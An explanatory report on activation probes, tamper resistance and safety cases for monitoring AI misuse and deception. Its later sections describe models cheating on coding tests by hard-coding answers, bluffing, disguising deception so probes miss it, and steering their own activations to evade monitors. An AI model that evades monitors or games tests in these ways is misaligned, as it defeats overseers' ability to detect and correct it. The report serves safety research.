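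A company that hosts a model with public weights can try to keep four things secret: the layer its probe reads, the threshold, and the probe's weights and training data. Hiding the layer adds little protection because an attacker can consider every layer. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has only 80. Hiding the threshold also adds little protection, as with a closed model.

Keeping the probe's weights secret offers some protection, but an attacker can train a stand-in probe on the public model. How well the stand-in predicts the real monitor depends on the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, as it does for a frozen probe after fine-tuning. At 80°, a change in activation that points directly against the stand-in's vector would lower the real probe's score by only 17% as much as the stand-in's, if the vectors have equal length. The angle is probably fairly small for probes trained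 on similar examples.

The activation-watermarking experiments of Aremu and colleagues suggest that attacks prepared against a stand-in monitor carry over to the real one. An ordinary probe missed more harmful replies from these attacks than from attacks that ignored monitoring. A secret random direction held up better, but a host that trains such a direction into its model no longer serves the public copy.

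The training data may be the most valuable secret. David and colleagues found that a probe can miss almost everything in a dataset it wasn't trained on, so an attacker who knew which kinds of prompt the provider had left out of training would know which ones the probe was likely to miss. But many developers train on the same public datasets, so their probes are likely to share some gaps.

Good test results on a closed model are also a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on a hosted model whose weights are public. Anthropic's red-teamers could not compute Claude's activations, so their failures are weak evidence about a service whose attackers can compute the model's activations. The host of a public model needs testers who have the weights and a stand-in for the host's probe.

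### Refusals that resist tampering

On a private copy, any protection has to be in the weights themselves. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and they measure it by the effort needed to undo it, in training steps, tokens or money. A claim about it might take this form:

*An attacker who spends less than B on changing the model cannot restore the harmful ability without losing more than a share u of the model's general ability.*

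*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would keep refusing harmful requests after someone changed them. The team applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. The team kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

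The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that weak may comply with a request for help with an attack but give useless advice.

Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.86 to 0.93 in preliminary tests, so size alone did not protect them.

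The extra defences helped little. One defence, TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format.

Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited tampering to 64 training steps and tuned a defence called Booster against that attack, the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tuned defence allowed a score of at least 0.82. A developer who reports tamper resistance therefore has to state the attacker's budget. Reported resistance also depends on who does the testing. Casper's team notes that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of training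 examples or more, while outside testers usually undo the same kinds of defence within several hundred steps.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

TamperBench tested refusals, which are easy to undo partly because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters this way. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological-threat terms, or about 8% of the main training set.

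The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model on unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as defences added after training could resist. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and nobody can stop someone who holds the weights from supplying it.

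Finer filters may do less damage to neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. Both figures describe models that no one has tampered with. The token filter had a smaller advantage under retraining, where it was about ten times as hard to undo as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

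A newer method, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), also trains the model against the material that the filter removes. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

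| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then removal after training | Document filter with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, undoing suppression took 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone, compared with three times for the smallest. Each token also takes about nine times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, so the total computation needed to undo suppression rose nearly 50-fold. But two million tokens is still only 0.01% of the largest model's training data, and the attacker eventually overcame every method. The models were also small, and results for medical knowledge may not hold for weapons knowledge.

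In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put sensitive knowledge into removable modules of the network. One of their models had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. With a module removed, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as one trained on data with that subject filtered out. This held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A developer could publish the core model and offer the full version only to vetted customers, behind a monitor. Storing the modules separately might also limit what a thief could take. However, the team's retraining tests allowed the attacker only about half a million tokens, so they don't show that the method would resist a determined attacker who holds the weights.

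Casper's team finds that data filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Can tamper resistance last?

Even the strongest pretraining data filters are still cheap to undo at the model sizes researchers have tested. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the 10,000 retraining steps in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time. They also ran their own test on protein sequence models, leaving viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data.

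Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. But retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

The hopeful view is that undoing the filter becomes more expensive as models grow. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase, the computation needed to restore language modelling on viral proteins rose by a factor of 32 to 83. If the cost grew only in proportion to size from there, undoing the filter on a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. If suppression during training multiplied that by 20, as it did in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the cost would be about $100,000 to $160,000. That would deter many individuals, though probably not a well-funded group.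 Nobody has tested either assumption on models that large.

On the pessimistic view, a published model stays the same while attackers' tools improve. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, a barrier that cost $100,000 to remove would cost about $34,000 after three years, even without better methods. Maiwald and colleagues tested only full retraining, and they consider cheaper attacks plausible. The price of training a comparable model without a filter also limits any such barrier, because no attacker would pay more than that to undo the filter.

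Both views depend on whether attackers can get the missing data. Maiwald's team used mostly public sequences, and the cost estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing them. For other kinds of dangerous knowledge, that work could cost far more than the computing. Casper's team considers it unclear how much that work would hinder attackers.

Current evidence suggests that tamper resistance can slow attackers down and make their work harder, but not that it can stop them. A cautious developer would therefore judge a model as if that resistance had already been removed. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that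 OpenAI had rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This kind of test provides evidence of how much a release adds to the danger, without assuming that anyone will run a monitor.

Few developers of open models report tests of what tampering could do. Casper's team reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned safety-related choices of training data, none mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests.

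### Checking a downloaded model

People who download a model can still use its activations to help check whether someone has removed its safety training. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) cites a study that found more than 8,000 collections of deliberately altered models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The altered models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

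AMS is a free scanner that checks a model's activations for signs of safety training. It runs pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain something harmful, and records the activations a little over a third of the way through the layers. It finds the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and reports how far apart the two groups are along it, in standard deviations. A scan takes only 10 to 40 seconds because the model does not need to write replies.

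| Type of model | Separation | What Google concludes |
|---|---|---|
| With its original safety training | 3.8 to 8.4 | Strong safety training |
| With refusals edited out of the weights | 3.3 | Partly degraded (warning) |
| Retrained as "uncensored" | 1.1 to 1.3 | Safety structure has collapsed (critical) |
| Base model, before any safety training | 0.69 | No safety structure |

The scanner clearly separated the "uncensored" models from the originals. The edited models were much closer to the originals, only half a standard deviation below the weakest one. Google tested 14 model configurations, too few to estimate how often the scanner would miss an altered model or raise a false alarm.

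The result for edited models also shows that a model can lose its refusals and still represent harm clearly. If the harmful and harmless scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a separation of 3.3 standard deviations would give an AUROC of 0.99. A company hosting such a model might therefore still be able to monitor it with a probe.

AMS can also compare a model with a trusted copy. A checksum is a better test when the two files should be identical, but it cannot distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. AMS may help with compressed copies, because compression changed the separation by less than 5%. However, someone trying to pass off an altered model as safe could try to preserve the pattern that AMS measures. The tool is public, and Bailey and colleagues showed that harmful behaviour can occur with activations that a probe classifies as benign. A weight holder who wants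 an unsafe model has no reason to run AMS.

### How long closed monitoring matters

Monitoring a closed model protects the public most while open models cannot do the same things. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the general gap at about four months. The gap seems longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate of six to seven months on GLM-5.3, the best open model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities.

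Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking skill in January and its monitor blocks every attempt to misuse it. If open models lag closed ones by six or seven months, attackers could get the same skill from an open model by July or August, with no monitor to evade. The monitor would have given defenders about half a year to find and fix the weaknesses that the skill exposes. By then the developer would probably have a more capable closed model, whose monitor would guard against misuse of a new set of skills.

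These lags come from benchmark scores and may not match the lag in a particular dangerous ability. An open model whose developer filtered virology out of the training data could be much further behind in that field, at least until someone retrained it on the missing data.

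## What changes if the model itself is the adversary?

A developer that keeps the weights can keep the monitor running, but the monitor still depends on activations that the model produces. This dependence matters more when the model causes harm that no user asked for. A model that writes software might cheat on the tests that check its work, or tell an honest user something it represents internally as false. A misuse probe learns mainly from people's harmful requests, so high recall on those requests is little evidence that it will detect harm the model initiates. Researchers who study this problem mostly use deception probes instead.

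The monitor relies on activations produced by the model it is monitoring, so training the model against the monitor's score may lower the score without making the model honest.

How serious a threat the model itself poses depends on whether it can influence its activations when asked, whether training pushes it to do so, and whether it would do so unprompted.

### Can a model influence its activations when asked?

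In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They chose a direction in the activations, measured how far each sentence's average activation lay along it, and turned the result into a label of 0 or 1. They gave the model up to 256 labeled sentences without explaining what the labels meant. The model then had to label a new sentence or produce activations that matched a given label.

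One direction came from a probe trained to tell moral from immoral behaviour. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The models reported and controlled the morality direction best, and did better on the leading components than on the minor ones. Their reports were much less accurate than an ideal observer's would have been. Ji-An's team concludes that models can monitor only a small part of their own activations.

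The model had a large effect on its activations when it wrote its own sentence, and a much smaller one when the researchers supplied the sentence. When writing its own sentences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama sometimes pushed its activations beyond their ordinary range.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the larger effects may not involve any access to activations. A model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 can simply write another kind sentence. To rule this out, they told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showed them only a score after each turn. Some sessions rewarded activations that a sentiment probe read as positive, some rewarded negative ones, and some gave random scores. On the sentiment data, the probe's reading rose over time in all three kinds of session. They found statistically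 significant control in some settings, but it was small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested Aoki's objection by letting one model write the sentences while another model's activations determined the score. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But it moved other models' scores about as far, so its success came at least partly from learning which sentences score well.

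The same team then fixed the sentence for ten models and measured

control = (change when told to raise the score) − (change when told to lower it)

Each change is measured relative to sessions that showed random scores. If a score rises by 30 points regardless of the instruction, the two changes cancel and the measured control is zero. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B showed the most control, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4, while the other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

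Baldelli's team also tested monitors for deception, immoral actions and four other concepts, using sentences that the monitors scored fairly high. None of the eight models learned to lower a monitor's score. Qwen3.5-27B showed about one point of control, entirely by raising the score, and letting the models reason first had no lasting effect. Scores for the same sentences drifted by tens of points over a session, regardless of the feedback the model received. This drift is a bigger problem for a deployed monitor than the models' control over their scores, because a threshold that works in short conversations may not work in long ones.

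Some forms of control over activations are easier. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues turned this task into a benchmark in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) and tested 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Every model could strengthen a concept in its activations on request, and most could return it to its usual level when told not to think about it. Nearly all could adjust the concept's strength by degrees, but none could confine the change to a chosen layer.

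The benchmark combines six measures into a score from 0 to 1, and the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, scored highest, and several of the newest scored near the bottom. Ji-An's team had found that larger models had more control, but they used a different task and tested only two model families. In two OLMo models, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

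Kowalski and colleagues also found that, in this simple task, an instruction alone could hide a concept from several kinds of monitor. That result may not apply to deception. A model can copy a sentence about a bus without using the concept of bread, but a model that deceives someone probably has to use what it represents about the truth. The instruction was also visible to anyone reading the transcript.

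Even when a model succeeds, it may have less control over its activations than the result suggests. A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a LessWrong post about the benchmark, points out that a model told to think about bread has to represent its instructions, which mention bread, so the measured change could partly reflect the instructions themselves.

### Does training push a model that way?

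In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. A developer can subtract a penalty for a high score on a deception probe. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much its word probabilities have changed. Training then maximises

task reward − λ × probe score − β × KL divergence

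where λ and β set the strength of the two penalties.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a probe's score can affect training. If training treats the score as a fixed number, it makes low-scoring answers more likely but does not directly change the score of any particular answer. If the gradient also passes through the probe, training can directly lower the score of the same answer by changing the activations behind it, without improving the model's behaviour.

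Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues studied the resulting behaviour in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). Earlier experiments had rewarded models directly for harmful output, which made the setting artificial. This team built coding tasks on which models learned to cheat without anyone asking them to, by writing programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The team then added a deception probe to the training signal and described three possible outcomes:

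- The model stays honest.
- The model deceives, and its activations change so that they no longer trigger the probe.
- The model deceives, but in text that the probe does not flag.

The activations changed whether or not training included the probe penalty, because reinforcement learning shifts a model's internal representations anyway. The penalty encouraged only the deceptive text that avoids the probe. The team shows mathematically that this is expected from policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models.

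Models stayed honest when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were strong enough. A made-up example shows why a developer might need both. Suppose an honest solution earns an average task reward of 0.4, with a probe score of 0. An open cheat earns 1, with a probe score of 0.9. For simplicity, both have a KL divergence of 0 from the model's usual writing. A disguised cheat also earns 1 and has a probe score of only 0.2, but it takes the model far from its usual writing, with a KL divergence of 3.

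| λ | β | Honest solution | Open cheat | Disguised cheat | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Open cheating |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.77 | Disguised cheating |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Honesty |

The model can still gain reward by cheating openly if the probe penalty is too weak, and it can learn to disguise its cheating if the KL penalty is too weak. The abstract on FAR.AI's website says that strong penalties "can yield" honest models, while the abstract of the conference version says they "reliably yield" them. Neither abstract gives penalty values, and values that work for one model and task may not work for another.

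Other work supports the finding that a probe can go wrong without any penalty. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the model for claiming that the statement followed, even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model ended up claiming this on nearly every puzzle, whether or not it was true.

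Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe for the correct answer before this training and never used it as a reward. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the model was bluffing. In models that ended up honest, it classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly at the same threshold. The threshold therefore failed in the models where a developer would need it. Ordinary fine-tuning also moves thresholds, but here the shift made the probe agree with the model's false answers.

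### Can a developer train against a probe and still use one?

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used the more direct method of passing the gradient through the probe. To study harmful answers, they started with a Llama model whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. At each step, the model answered some prompts, the probe scored the answers, and training pushed the scores down. A KL penalty protected the model's other abilities.

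When the team kept the probe frozen, the training penalty fell to zero but the models remained harmful. Refitting the probe after every step sharply reduced their harmfulness. The table gives average harmfulness on 40 requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before | One frozen probe | One updated probe | Group of 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
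| Llama 3 8B, refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The same approach made Qwen3-14B more honest on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the answers it gives without pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one updated probe, and to between 70% and 75% with groups of probes. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team chose the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts it used to measure them.

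After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (0.98 to 0.99) almost as well as before. But the new probes needed labelled examples, and these figures come from the same kind of data the probes were fitted on. On MASK itself, new honesty probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, though detection was already weak before training, at 0.73.

The training also had side effects. The models almost never refused a harmful request openly, and often treated it as a request for something harmless or produced broken text. A probe penalty specifies what the model should avoid, but not what a good answer looks like. The honesty training did not have this problem, and the model's answers stayed coherent.

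Libon's team found a more serious weakness when they fine-tuned the Llama models again, on 400 harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one probe-trained model and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in the original Llama with its ordinary safety training. A provider that relied on this method could therefore lose the benefit as soon as an honest customer fine-tuned the model.

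Fel's team had better results with a different kind of frozen monitor. They kept a copy of the model from before training and used it to read what the new model wrote. Training doesn't change the copy, just as it didn't change the separate model that Guan's team monitored, so the new model can lower its score only by writing something different. At the same level of usefulness, this method produced models that were less harmful and easier to monitor afterwards than those trained with Libon's updated probes. A model could still learn to write harmful text that the copy reads as harmless, the kind of deception that Taufeeque's team found the penalty encourages.

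Whether a property "remains detectable" also depends on how much of the monitor a developer is willing to change. Fel and colleagues grade such claims on five levels. The strictest reuses the original probe, and the others allow, in turn, a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a different layer and a different model. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model not to rely on a direction linked to flattering agreement with the user. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

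A developer who checks only with new linear probes can wrongly conclude that information is gone. In an experiment on images, a method for erasing information about the background left a new linear probe with an AUROC of 0.59, little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe at the same layer scored above 0.98.

### Would a model hide its activations unprompted?

As a test case, researchers in *Neural Chameleons* (2025) trained models to conceal their internal states. The results show that concealment is possible, but not that ordinary models do it.

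The experiments on control give some reason to doubt that current open models could evade a monitor during a conversation. Baldelli's team showed eight models a monitor's exact score after every turn and asked them to lower it, and they failed. A deployed model normally gets neither the score nor the request. But the eight models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the team does not rule out that larger ones would do better. Failure within one conversation is also weak evidence of what a model could learn over thousands of training steps.

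### Should developers train against probes at all?

Using a probe in training might let the developer reward honesty more directly. Ordinary training rewards answers that look good to a grader, so a capable model could learn to look honest without being honest. Taufeeque's team considers deception probes "viable training signals" for tasks that invite cheating.

Critics worry that the same training could keep the developer from detecting bad behavior. Libon and colleagues cite Zvi Mowshowitz's essay "The Most Forbidden Technique" (2025) for the view that developers should never train on interpretability tools, because models may learn to evade the tools without behaving any better. Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that research on such training is reasonable, and Libon's team agrees that both the benefits and the risks need more study. Kowalski and colleagues advise against training models on activation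 monitors, or on their own benchmark, because this could hide the models' ability to control their activations instead of removing it.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a developer could discover a failure afterwards. New probes usually worked in the published experiments, which favours the optimists. But the researchers knew which answers were harmful or dishonest, so they could label examples and fit new probes. A developer may not know when a much more capable model is lying, and would then have no reliable labels.

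One compromise is to train against some probes and keep others only for testing. If the training probe's score improves but the held-out probe's does not, the developer has reason to suspect that the model has learned to evade the training probe instead of becoming honest. This test works only if the two probes differ enough. A second linear probe fitted to the same examples would be almost a copy of the first. Using different examples, another layer or a nonlinear probe would make the test more independent.

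A very different probe may also be less accurate. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that probes refitted for the coding task still separated cheating from honest code after training, while refitted general deception probes did much worse.

A held-out probe also stops being independent if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes. Suppose each new version is still deceptive but has a 10% chance of passing by luck. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The developer has then selected a deceptive model that passes the probe, even though no gradient went through the probe during training. The same happens if the developer uses the probe to filter training data or to choose between finished models. To keep the test meaningful, the developer has to use the probe rarely and treat a failure as a reason to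 investigate the training method.

### Which claims hold if nobody has trained against the monitor?

A developer that has never used a monitor in training, even to select models, can base a detection claim about the finished model on tests of that model. Training then puts no direct pressure on the measured recall and false-positive rate. But the developer has to measure both, and set the threshold, after all other training has finished. Bottman and Oblomkov's old probe, for example, would have passed an AUROC check while misclassifying most of the bluffs.

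The tests also need examples in which the model deceives. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that earlier deception probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception. The same paper shows that a probe can do very badly without such contrasts. There, a model had to report a value of 0 or 1 as a letter, using a code that changed at random, so the letter alone did not reveal the value.

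If the model always answers truthfully, the true value and the reported value are always equal, so a probe can learn to track the reported value instead of the true one. Similarly, the toy probe used only h1 because h1 and h2 were always equal. When the model answered falsely, probes fitted only to truthful answers had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked almost every case backwards. Probes fitted to a mixture of truthful and false answers reached 1.000, even on a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer falsely, so the activations still contained information about the true value.

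Baldelli's monitors scored the same sentence very differently as the conversation grew, so a claim about a model that works as an agent for hours also needs tests that run for hours.

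## How can a developer state a claim that the evidence supports?

Recall, false-positive rates and red-team hours describe how well a monitor works. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much harm is likely to follow. A safety case connects these measurements to the likely harm through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other hazardous industries have since adopted them.

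*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which allows for two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model can't help anyone cause severe harm. A monitor matters only in a "red teamed" case, which the developer needs if the model can give such help. That case is based on how hard testers find it to get past the safeguards.

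Real attackers may put in far more effort than testers, so Shah's team recommends giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds. The testers start from the safety case and look for ways to break its assumptions, which might include the assumption that the classifiers detect questions about a particular step in making a biological weapon. Shah's team says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

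### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that risk. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer's top claim is that the assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which could be measured in deaths per year.

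Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, using any wording and order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. These curves are more informative than knowing only whether anyone succeeded. A red-teamer who needs 30 hours for the first answer and a minute for each later one has probably found a universal jailbreak, unlike one who needs ten hours for every answer.

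Banning testers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, it tells testers when they would have been banned. A second team works out how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total for each ban. If a tester spends 20 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned four times, and a new account takes ten hours to get, the adjusted time is 60 hours.

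The developer combines the adjusted curves and uses them to estimate how far the safeguards delay a misuser. Suppose someone using the unguarded assistant would make two requests a day and have a 30% chance of success after 50 days. If getting past the safeguards for the same 100 requests takes another 150 days, the person reaches that 30% chance only after 200 days. Experts also estimate how long people would keep trying. If half of all attempts last 50 days but only 2% last 200, the safeguards stop most people simply by exhausting their patience. The added harm per year is then

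added harm = attempts × harm per success × (success rate with the guarded assistant − success rate with no assistant)

Each success rate is an average over how long attempts last. The monitor's recall matters only through the time an attacker loses to refusals and bans, and does not appear in this formula.

The developer has to defend each assumption behind the estimate. The requests must represent what real misusers would ask, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the deployed ones. The testers must be more skilled on average than novices, be well paid for succeeding, and have no stake in the company that would reward them for failing. The safeguards must also stay in place. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model.

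Clymer's team also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, risk took three months to rise above the threshold, so a developer that fixed the problem within one month would be in time. This approach works only for harms that develop slowly. In May 2025, Anthropic based its weapons safeguards on a similar expectation that misusers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A two-day cyberattack would be over long before a one-month deadline, and Clymer's team leaves such cases unsolved.

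### The access assumption carries the argument

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows which assumption matters most. It covers 1,000 people a year who want to misuse a model, first through a monitored service and then with leaked weights.

| | Monitored service | Leaked weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who persist long enough to get past the safeguards | 5% | 100% |
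| Share of those whom the provider does not ban first | 20% | 100% |
| Share of those who go on to cause harm | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful events per year | 1 | 100 |

If attackers have the weights, they don't have to get past a monitor or avoid a ban, so the two middle factors become 1 and the expected number of events rises a hundredfold. Even a 1% chance that the weights are available all year would therefore raise the expected number of events from 1 to about 2 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100). A better probe that halved the share of people who persist would prevent about half an event per year, while the 1% chance of a leak adds about one.

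The figure of 100 is probably too high. The 950 people who would have given up are likely to be less capable than the 50 who persist, so fewer than 10% of them might cause harm. A thief might also keep the weights private. But even if a leak led to only 20 events, a 5% chance of a leak would still roughly double the expected total.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives very little support for its claim that the safeguards will stay in place. It cites the developer's procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. For a valuable model, that judgement needs its own security case. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does list weight security among its protections against misuse, alongside classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls.

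The access assumption can also fail without a theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A claim about the public service could have been true during that period, but it would not have covered these people. A developer therefore needs a list of every route to the model, with evidence that the monitor runs on each one.

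### What does a probe add if an unknown bypass may exist?

Given the results of Bailey and colleagues, a developer can rarely rule out the existence of a prompt that gets harmful output past its probe. A safety case only has to claim that few misusers will find and use such a prompt before the provider responds.

A probe can support that claim if its errors differ from those of the other safeguards. Shah and colleagues recommend combining probes with text classifiers and human review because the methods have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", though they note that the research they cite did not measure the benefit. Anthropic has since measured a benefit on stored attacks, but a safety case requires testers to attack the probe and the text classifier together.

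The probe may also make an attack harder, because the attacker has to find a prompt that gets a useful answer and keeps the probe's score low, without being able to see that score. How much this reduces harm depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Among people planning a months-long project, raising the time needed from one hour to two would deter almost nobody, but raising it from 100 days to 200 might deter most.

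Failed attempts can also give the provider early warning. Suppose a probe has a 30% chance of flagging each attempt, independently of the others. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The provider may then be able to investigate the account before the attacker finds a prompt that works, unless the attacker has practised elsewhere. Once the provider knows about an attack, it can also fix the probe quickly, because probes are easy to retrain and make stricter (Shah et al.). This helps a developer that has promised to respond within a month.

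None of this quantifies the probe's contribution, so a cautious developer could estimate how long an attacker would need to get past the other safeguards and treat any delay from the probe as a safety margin. The safety case would then still hold if someone found a way around the probe.

### How much do failed attacks prove?

Red-teaming that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found a weakness had there been one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of this evidence by how much a result should change the odds that the tested system is a weaker one rather than a stronger one. Suppose the weaker system gives harmful output on 1% of test prompts, the stronger one does so on 0.5%, and the tested system is equally likely to be either. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the probability that it is the weaker one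 falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers that probability only to 44%.

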